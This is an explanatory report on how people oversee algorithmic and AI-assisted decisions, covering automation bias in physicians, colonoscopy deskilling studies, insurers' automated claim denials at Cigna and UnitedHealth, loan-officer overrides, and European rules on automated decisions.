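About 70% of the physicians in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Assessors who did not know each physician's group scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The physician's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the unaltered group and 76.1% in the group with planted errors.

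Those averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, physicians lost about 28 points on each case where the advice was wrong. Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the results cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so some of the gap may be the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), added warnings.

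### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

These findings seem to contradict the chest X-ray experiment, where radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Physicians have also ignored good advice from language models. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

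A doctor can gain too little from an AI's good suggestions and still be misled by its bad ones, for example by moving a little towards every suggestion. Deciding how much weight to give the AI on average is different from knowing when it is wrong.

Sánchez proposes that the effort of checking explains much of the difference between tasks. When software draws a box around a possible growth, the doctor can look inside the box and decide within seconds. When a language model proposes a diagnosis, checking it takes much the same reasoning as working it out from scratch, so a busy doctor is tempted to judge it by how plausible it sounds. The idea is untested, and it does not fit Dratsch's experiment, where the radiologists had the mammograms on the screen to check and most of them still went along with the wrong ratings.

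Many clinics now use language models to draft replies to messages that patients send online. In a study by Biro and colleagues, physicians missed most of the errors planted in such drafts. To find an error, a reviewer has to compare a fluent paragraph with the patient's record, and nothing in the paragraph shows where to look.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found that clinicians in pilot schemes in real clinics seldom used model-drafted messages, and edited nearly all of those they did use. The edits show that clinicians read the drafts, but a doctor can fix the tone of a message and still miss a wrong dose. The drafts did not reliably save time, though many clinicians felt that their workload had eased. An employer who asks staff whether such a tool helps may therefore get a more favourable result than one who times their work.

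### How much of this would happen in a clinic

Most of these experiments used far higher error rates than a hospital would tolerate. The mammogram suggestions were wrong 30% of the time in the main part of the test, half the cases given to the affected physicians in Pakistan contained a planted error, and the heartbeat AI finished with no right answers. Researchers use such high rates because they would otherwise need thousands of cases to observe a few mistakes.

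The total harm from wrong suggestions shrinks as the AI's error rate falls. Inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were about 60 percentage points less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong than when it was right. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, their overall accuracy is about 18 points lower than with an AI that never errs, and if 3% are wrong, it is about 1.8 points lower.

That calculation assumes that people are equally likely to miss an error however rare errors are, which is probably too optimistic. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, and a doctor who has seen an AI succeed for months has better grounds for trusting it than someone who first used it an hour ago. The experiments therefore probably overstate the total accuracy a hospital would lose, but may understate how likely a doctor is to miss any particular error.

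Artificial settings could bias the results either way. No patient depended on the answers, so participants may have taken less care than usual. They also saw only part of the information a doctor would normally have. A doctor who can examine the patient and look up earlier tests has more chances to notice that an AI's answer is wrong. On the other hand, real clinics add interruptions and time pressure. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) points out that most randomized trials of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written cases. In a consultation, the doctor is still gathering the facts when the AI makes its suggestion.

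The poor performance of at least one real model has escaped notice. The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns that a patient may be developing a life-threatening reaction to infection, was running in hundreds of American hospitals before anyone independent had evaluated it. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, its AUROC was only 0.63, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

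A clinician at the bedside sees one alert at a time and has little chance of working out such figures. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers should share responsibility for detecting malfunctions, because they can track a model's results over thousands of patients. Individual doctors can still report odd cases, but it is unrealistic to expect each of them to discover that a system has failed, since most of the heartbeat participants could not do so after ten wrong answers in a row.

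### Whether using AI erodes the skill to check it

Doctors may work with the same AI for years, far longer than any of these tests lasted. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use weakens the skills reviewers need. Experienced reviewers get out of practice, as Bainbridge warned, and newcomers may never develop those skills.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in systems that learn from human approval, though they have not measured it. Tired reviewers tend to approve answers that are confident and easy to skim. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of quality, they will train the model to produce more such answers, and its mistakes will become harder to see.

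The best evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. AI tools now mark possible growths on the screen during the examination.

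Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were part of a trial in which the AI was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, with a margin of error that put the drop between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

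A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effects of anything else that changed in those months. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but for more than a third of patients they did not know the reason for the examination.

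The detection rate in examinations with the AI switched on was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, though that difference could be chance. The lower rate could be a sign that the new patients had fewer adenomas, which would have reduced detection both with and without AI.

Budzyń and colleagues prefer another explanation. They suggest that the AI did raise detection, from 22.4% to 25.3%, but that exposure to AI had already lowered the starting rate. If so, earlier trials may have overestimated the benefits of AI, because the doctors in their comparison groups were often using it on other patients.

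A much larger American study makes it harder to explain the benefit away like this, because the doctors without the tool had no AI at work to dull their skills. The study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies in veterans' hospitals and compared whole facilities with and without the tool. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that detection rose by four points at facilities that adopted the AI and fell slightly at those that did not.

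Chance may also have inflated the Polish result. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest drops, as expected if those rates were high partly by luck. About two-thirds of the overall fall came from the five women among the 19 doctors, who performed only about a quarter of the examinations. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, the same rate the men ended on. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination did not change.

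Others accept the drop but object to calling it a loss of skill. In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation" instead, suggesting that doctors shift their attention when a tool takes over part of a task. Doctors may spend less effort scanning each frame for growths and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. The researchers argue that this shift becomes dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. But a reviewer needs those same abilities to catch the AI's mistakes. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their own work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

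### Later studies of colonoscopy

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had the AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, the researchers counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. This measure is rougher than the adenoma rate because it depends on the doctor's estimate of size. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

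| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group did significantly better or worse after using it than before. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a fall of up to about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp, a little less than the 31% fall that Budzyń and colleagues estimated in Poland. A 31% fall therefore looks unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The less experienced doctors gained more than a year of extra practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

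Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Perhaps doctors who are used to prompts search less actively on a day without them, and recover once the prompts are gone for good. That would be a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill. This explanation fits an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they had AI support.

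Results from Japan fit this explanation less well. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so its doctors also had AI for some patients and not for others. Detection without AI did not decline over three years. But doctors could have improved through ordinary practice in that time, which might have masked a loss, and the study covered only one hospital.

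The case for lasting loss of skill is therefore weak in colonoscopy, the field where researchers have studied it most. Mitchell and colleagues' argument could still hold, because it mainly concerns AI agents. A doctor using a polyp detector still steers the camera and examines every growth, and so keeps practising most of the job, whereas someone overseeing an agent that writes a whole program or report has much less to do.

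### Keeping reviewers in practice

Mitchell and colleagues propose some precautions that would make sense even if lasting loss of skill turns out to be rare. One is for reviewers to work regularly without AI, which van de Sande and colleagues also recommend for colonoscopy. This maintains their skill and, if the hospital records the results, shows whether their performance is slipping. Others are enforced breaks and rotation between tasks.

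Hospitals also need a way to tell whether reviewers are checking the AI's answers. How often they overrule the AI is a poor guide. As Sánchez notes, a rate near zero may mean that doctors accept everything, or that the AI is accurate. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking at review times as well. If reviewers spend no longer on complicated cases than on simple ones, they may have stopped reading them.

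Planting known errors in the AI's output gives a more direct answer, because the hospital knows which items the reviewer should reject. A missed error could prompt a break or retraining. But this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and staff who know that managers are scoring them may learn to spot the planted errors rather than the real ones. The hospital would also need a reliable way to remove missed planted errors before they reach a patient.

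## Health insurance claims reviewed in seconds

Insurers rarely publish how long their reviewers spend on a case, but in 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported figures from the internal records of Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Many American states require a company doctor (a medical director) to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna's system for these reviews, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), lists tests and treatments with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers each one necessary. When a clinic sends a bill, the software compares the diagnosis code with the list. If the codes match, Cigna pays; otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director as a denial ready for signature.

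Former employees told the reporters that medical directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of these denials for a $350 vitamin D test. The test had confirmed a deficiency his doctor suspected. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

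### One hundred hours of review

At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials would take one person 100 hours, or two and a half 40-hour weeks. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would take about 40 hours at that pace.

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment took 2.8 minutes per patient. At that speed, reviewing 300,000 claims would take 14,000 hours, or more than 40 doctors working full time for two months. Even at one minute per claim, it would take about 15 doctors.

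Cigna had a financial reason to avoid conventional reviews. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which a nurse screened and a doctor then reviewed, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. For cheap tests, it had cost less to pay the bill. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to its list for quick review, and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, less than a conventional review would have cost, so the saving depended on review being almost free.

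### Cigna's reply

In a public statement, Cigna describes PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster. It covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and Cigna automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through it. Patients have already been treated when their claims are reviewed, and clinics in Cigna's network should not bill them for a refused claim. A clinic can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Cigna adds that the savings go to its clients, such as employers, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

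Much of this may be true. If the 300,000 denials were the remaining 6%, Cigna put about five million claims through PxDx in those two months and paid 4.7 million of them, which is a useful service. But that doesn't show a patient how carefully anyone reviewed a denial, which is what the complaint was about.

Cigna says that its medical directors review the claims where codes don't match, though it gives no figure for how long they take. But Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews them. In court, Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" but quoted Muney's account of the system's purpose in its own defence, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*.

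Cigna also says that PxDx only matches codes and involves no AI. This seems fair, but with or without AI, a doctor who sees only the codes the software has already compared has no way to catch its mistakes.

One could reasonably argue that a published rule can settle a claim for a chemical peel without a doctor's individual attention. That argument supports denying such claims automatically and saying so openly, but it gives no reason to put a doctor's name on the letter.

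Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd rejected some of their claims but allowed them to file a fourth amended complaint (Hilton, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. Under the timetable the two sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they would still be arguing in March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. A second proposed class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

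### nH Predict and the end of a nursing-home stay

The litigation over nH Predict involves far more expensive care. The tool estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for instance in a skilled nursing facility. Its developer, naviHealth, began managing such care in 2019 for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for people over 65. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020.

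In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth used the tool's predictions in place of doctors' judgement to cut off payment. They say the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million other patients, then sets a target discharge date. They cite reporting by STAT, a health news outlet, that managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined or dismissed those who deviated. They also allege a 90% error rate, which they infer from successful appeals.

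UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies all of those allegations. The company admits that it can decide on coverage before or during a stay, and that outside bodies can overturn its denials. It also admits paying $2.5 billion for naviHealth.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's own account of the process. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. If they can't establish that care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians with eight to twelve weeks of training in the job. The physician reviews the patient's clinical information and decides.

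On paper this is much better than signing denials in batches, and it makes approval easier than denial. But a prediction could still affect the outcome without replacing a physician. If coordinators have to explain every stay that lasts longer than predicted, they will refer more of those patients, and physicians will consider ending care mainly for people the tool has flagged. The memorandum doesn't give the number of cases each physician handles, so nobody can yet repeat the Cigna calculation for UnitedHealth.

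Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides state law, but let two contract claims continue. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth honored its written statement that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) then required the company to produce documents on whether it designed the tool to replace physicians, on how it paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors, and on its internal AI Review Board. UnitedHealth did not have to disclose the source code or data. The court expressly left open whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

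That order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing suggests the software may have contributed, but naviHealth also brought new staff and procedures, and a higher denial rate isn't evidence of how many denials were wrong.

*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for their insurance because their premiums paid for a review process they didn't get. UnitedHealth has responded with the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. In May, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask for class-action status and set a trial-ready date of December 2027. At a hearing in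 September, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed the new defence and invited proposals for later deadlines, so those dates may be pushed back.

Humana faces a similar case in Kentucky. In its *Defendant's Answer and Affirmative Defenses to Plaintiffs' First Amended Complaint* (2025), the insurer likewise maintains that physicians made every denial individually and that nH Predict made none.

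### What a reviewer needs in order to disagree

A reviewer needs the patient's file to find good reasons to disagree with the software, because the codes on a bill rarely show why a particular patient is an exception. The reviewer also needs time to read the file and the authority to change the outcome without asking the people who set the savings target.

Reviewers must also be able to override the software without penalty. This is harder to check, because the penalty can be indirect. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared, so a doctor who stopped to open files would have scored worse, even if nobody earned a bonus for denials. The alleged 1% target at UnitedHealth would penalize overrides more directly, if the plaintiffs can prove it. The company has said it uses the tool only as "a guide", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives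 UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

Time is the easiest of these conditions for an outsider to test. They can multiply the number of decisions by the shortest time needed to read a file, then compare the result with the hours reviewers worked. If the hours fall far short, most of the review did not happen, whatever the written procedure requires. An average can still mislead, since a doctor might sign 49 easy cases at once and spend ten minutes on the fiftieth. Logs of which files reviewers opened would show whether that happened.

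Enough time makes real review possible, but a reviewer can still spend it agreeing with the machine, so passing this test proves much less than failing it. The physicians in Pakistan had been trained to use AI and had more than 12 minutes per case, yet planted errors in ChatGPT's advice still lowered their scores.

### Reading the appeal figures

Critics of both systems point to the share of denials that patients overturn on appeal. The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case put it at more than 90%. ProPublica reported that the Republican congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers cited a rate of about 80% in a letter to Cigna about PxDx, but that figure was for requests made before treatment, not for PxDx claims.

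Such numbers can't be read as error rates. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, 50 patients appeal and 40 of them win. The success rate is 80%, but the insurer has reversed only 4% of its denials. The appeals alone are compatible with an error rate anywhere from 4%, if all the unchallenged denials were correct, to 99%, if they were all wrong.

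The patients who appeal are not a random sample either. People with strong cases and helpful doctors are probably more likely to try, which would make denials look worse than they are. But someone who is very ill may give up on a good case, and many people will pay a bill of a few hundred dollars to avoid the trouble. An appeal can also succeed because the clinic supplied a missing document, and the original denial may have been reasonable without it. Losing an appeal doesn't prove that the denial was right, as van Terheyden's first attempt shows.

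The plaintiffs base their claim that only about 0.2% of patients appeal on a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which serve mostly younger people, not on a study of Medicare Advantage.

A high success rate is still a good reason to investigate. An independent review of randomly chosen denials, in which the reviewers read the files, would be a better measure. A sample of 400 would give the error rate to within about five percentage points and would take very little work compared with 300,000 decisions.

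### Rules on who must decide

Some states had rules on how insurers review claims before PxDx became public. California required insurers to conduct a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a medical director who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to meet the state's requirement of objective and flexible review.

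California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is more specific. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional, not software, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and they must first consider the treating clinician's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. The law covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so an insurer would gain little by arguing that its system only matches codes. But state insurance law generally doesn't apply to plans in which an employer pays the claims itself and hires an insurer to run the plan.

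Since September 2025, Texas has barred automated systems from making adverse decisions, in whole or in part, and its insurance commissioner can audit how insurers use these systems. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial personally. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

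Medicare Advantage plans are subject mainly to federal rules. Since 2024 they have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review a denial before the plan issues it. Medicare's guidance from February 2024 allows plans to use software to predict a length of stay, but they may not end post-acute care based on that prediction alone. Ending care this way is very close to what UnitedHealth is accused of, though most of the period in dispute came before the rule.

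The government has since brought AI-assisted review into traditional Medicare. Under its WISeR pilot, which began in six states in January 2026, technology companies screen requests for selected services that the government considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some nerve-stimulator implants. Only a licensed clinician may decide that a request fails Medicare's criteria. These clinicians work for the companies, which earn a share of the spending they avert. Medicare adjusts the payments for quality and audits the decisions, but the companies still have a financial interest in the outcome.

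None of these rules sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload for reviewers. Any deadlines they set are meant to stop patients waiting too long, and if anything encourage faster review. The rules also don't address automation bias, which the European Union's AI Act mentions by name. An insurer could therefore give each doctor the complete file and full authority to approve the claim, but also assign that doctor several thousand other files to finish in a week. A regulator with audit powers could detect this by asking for the number of denials each doctor signed and the hours that doctor worked.

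## Loan decisions and the European duty of human oversight

A credit score is a number that expresses how likely an applicant is to repay on time. A model trained on data about past borrowers estimates this probability, and the lender, or an agency that sells scores, converts it to a scale. The lender's rules turn the score into a recommendation on whether to lend, how much and at what interest rate. A loan officer sees the recommendation, often with the main reasons for it, and makes the decision.

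The officer overrides the model's recommendation by approving someone it would refuse, refusing someone it would approve, or changing the terms. Many lenders ask for a written reason or a manager's approval for an override, so agreeing with the model takes less effort.

A lender can check afterwards only those of these overrides that led to a loan, because it can see whether the borrower defaults. If an officer turns away someone the model would have approved, the lender doesn't find out whether that person would have repaid.

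### Letting lenders adjust the credit line

In *Machine plus man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) ran a randomised experiment to test whether lenders do better with more freedom to adjust a model's output. The lenders were suppliers offering trade credit, which lets business customers pay for goods later. They bought the model's scores from Credit2B. The working-paper version, *Machine + Man* (2019), covers 428 lenders and nearly 500,000 customers.

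Credit2B uses a neural network, trained on payment records, financial statements and other data, to estimate the chance that a customer will pay on time. It converts this into a score from 0 to 100. To recommend a credit line, it works out how much a lender could have outstanding with that customer if the score were a perfect 100, then reduces the figure to match the actual score.

The average lender had more than 7,000 customers, far too many to assess from scratch each month. Most lenders also needed Credit2B's report on file before they could approve credit. Some had to follow the recommendation strictly, while others could depart from it slightly or could do so with a senior manager's consent.

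On 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the lenders got an on-screen slider, initially set to the recommended credit line. An email told them to move it towards "Conservative" or "Aggressive" when they had their own information about a customer. Moving the slider changed the figure in the credit report, so a lender could disagree with the model and still have the paperwork for approval. The other half still saw a fixed number. Neither group knew about the experiment.

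The gap between recommended and actual lending grew 18% more among lenders with the slider. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and did not lend more in total. Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more in their portfolios than in those of the other lenders. Their customers' credit scores from Experian, a separate agency, rose two to three points more, from an average of about 71. Sales orders also grew 68% more, which seems a large effect for a slider to have in two months.

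The improvement in payments came mainly from private companies with no Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn account. For listed companies, and for private ones with social media, lenders with the slider did no better than those without it. Costello and colleagues conclude that discretion helps when the lender has information about a customer that the model lacks and that can't be supplied to it. One supplier's file, for example, recorded a customer's promise to pay eventually, out of gratitude for generous initial terms.

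According to the working paper, customers that several suppliers were competing for paid worse when lenders had the slider. Those lenders may have knowingly accepted more risk to win orders, a goal the model doesn't account for because it predicts only late payment. The published abstract describes the pattern differently and lists competitive markets among the places where the slider's effects were strongest.

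Sutherland, in *Technology is changing lending*, notes that the extra departures from the model were concentrated on newer customers, whom lenders have had the least time to get to know. Lenders had told Costello and colleagues that they investigate customers most thoroughly at the start, when the model has few transactions to learn from. This is plausible, but it rests only on those conversations. Sutherland also explores an alternative, salience: the slider may have worked by drawing lenders' attention to the credit line.

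The experiment has other weaknesses. Credit2B's system did not save the slider positions, so the researchers inferred slider use from the amounts lent. Costello also sits on the company's advisory board. Most importantly for complementarity, lenders without the slider did not simply follow the model's recommendations. Across the sample, lending differed from the recommendation by 62% on average. The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less, and cannot show that a person and a model together beat the model alone.

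### Overrides that pay and overrides that don't

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on car loans in which loans approved by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than loans approved through the usual human process. The two performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but on riskier and more complicated ones the people did worse while the algorithm's performance stayed fairly steady. This complicates any lender's plan to use deferral by automating the easy loans and leaving the hard ones to staff.

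But the people in that comparison were working in place of the algorithm. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied loan officers who made the final decisions after receiving an AI's recommendations. The officers worked for a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, which had relied on officers until 2020 and on AI alone from 2021. In mid-2023 the lender brought officers back, partly because a new cap on interest rates limited the rates the AI could set for risky borrowers.

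The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve a loan and at what amount, rate and term. The lender then randomly assigns the application to an officer, who meets the applicant online for about half an hour before deciding. The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024.

| | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average credit line | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
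| Average interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Average term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Average profit per loan | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

The officers' credit lines were 27% larger than the AI's, but their profits were only 9% higher. Much of the gain seems to come from lending more rather than choosing better. The officers' changes reduced profit on about 43% of the loans. The AI's profit estimate assumes that borrowers would have been just as likely to default on its terms, and neither profit figure deducts the officers' pay.

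Officers added more value when they used information that the AI lacked. A model counts a pending lawsuit as a warning sign, but one officer learned that the borrower was the plaintiff. Another officer recorded that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business.

Loan officers added less value when they came from the borrower's home town, and when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues (the company displays everyone's progress on a large screen). Their decisions were also worse in the last working hour on Fridays, at the busiest times of day and around public holidays, which fits psychological research on fatigue. They also did worse when they asked again for figures that the AI had already processed. One officer told the researchers that "we have better judgement than the model".

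In July 2024 the company began appraising officers on the quality of their loans as well as the number. After that, favouritism and target-chasing did less damage, but fatigue and distrust of the AI did more. These are correlations, but they are more credible than most because applications were assigned at random.

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports complementarity in the strict sense in a field experiment, where evaluators working with an algorithm made better loan decisions than either made alone. The experiment varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons.

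In the ASU News interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said the gains came from a fairly small set of cases in which evaluators corrected a mistake, and that disagreeing with the algorithm too often made decisions worse. Seeing the algorithm's reasons helped evaluators choose when to disagree, though it did not make them disagree much more often. They tended to object when the factors the algorithm highlighted seemed inconsistent with each other, and those objections were more likely to be right. As a result, they refused fewer people who would have repaid, without a significant rise in bad loans.

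Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, report a similar pattern at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators did best when they had both plenty of information and the machine's explanation, and this combination also reduced gender bias. Explanations made no difference on average in the 2024 meta-analysis, so their benefit in lending may depend on having enough of the applicant's details to check an explanation against.

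### A biased recommender and 1,411 professionals

European lawmakers expect overseers to protect applicants from discrimination as well as lenders from losses. The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany to test whether overseers do this (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

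The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. To simulate work, each added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. To simulate borrowing, each received a stake worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and chose how much to give back. The researchers then trained models that used age, education, income and an interview score to predict who would do well. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and the "fair" ones did not. Leaving out gender and nationality cut accuracy in the lending task from 91.7% to 84.5%, though both figures may be too high because the researchers did not use a separate test set.

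Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third of the professionals worked without AI, a third used the fair AI and a third used the generic one, which strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans. The screen showed the AI's mark for each characteristic, so anyone using the generic AI could see that applicants got a higher mark for being male. The researchers also told this group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed.

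The professionals gave as much weight to advice from the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as to advice from the fair AI. Without AI, they had favoured women over men. This gap disappeared with the fair AI, but the generic AI led them to discriminate against women, and also against Italians. The German and Italian professionals tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and the fair AI didn't remove this bias.

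These results occurred even though the professionals did not follow the AI closely. When it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment similarly gave the AI too little weight. Reviewers can therefore pass on some of a model's bias even if they don't trust the model very much.

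The researchers later interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw their job as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They thought they were better than an AI at judging an applicant's particular situation and softer qualities. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they had no feedback on whether their decisions were right.

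Five minutes of arithmetic is a poor proxy for doing a job, and returning a few euros in a game is a poor proxy for repaying a mortgage. The professionals also never met the applicants, so they couldn't gather the kind of information that made the officers in Zhejiang useful. But the screen showed that the AI was awarding points for gender, so they didn't need an interview to notice it.

### What European law requires

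Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the applicant explicitly consents. If the lender relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can put their own case, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

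The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a bank could pay someone to approve whatever the score indicates. The EU's Court of Justice addressed a version of this problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit-scoring agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked about the score, the agency outlined its method but withheld the details, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it only supplied scores and its customers made the decisions.

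The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's final step counted, applicants would be less protected, because the scoring agency could deny having decided anything and the bank could not explain the score.

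A score therefore still falls under Article 22 if the officer reviewing it nearly always follows it. This goes further than the American insurance rules, which mostly specify who must review a denial. But the judgment doesn't specify how often a lender must depart from its scores to avoid drawing strongly on them. A bank might respond by giving its officers real discretion, or by encouraging enough overrides to look independent. *Better together*, an article on oversight and fairness in the AI Act, traces a legal link between fairness and human intervention to this judgment and an earlier one on airline passenger records. The Joint Research Centre's results give reason to doubt that human intervention alone makes decisions fairer.

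The AI Act adds duties for the system's developer and for the organisation using it. It classes AI as high-risk if it evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores, unless its purpose is to detect financial fraud. This category covers only natural persons, so a tool for scoring companies, like Credit2B's, would fall outside it.

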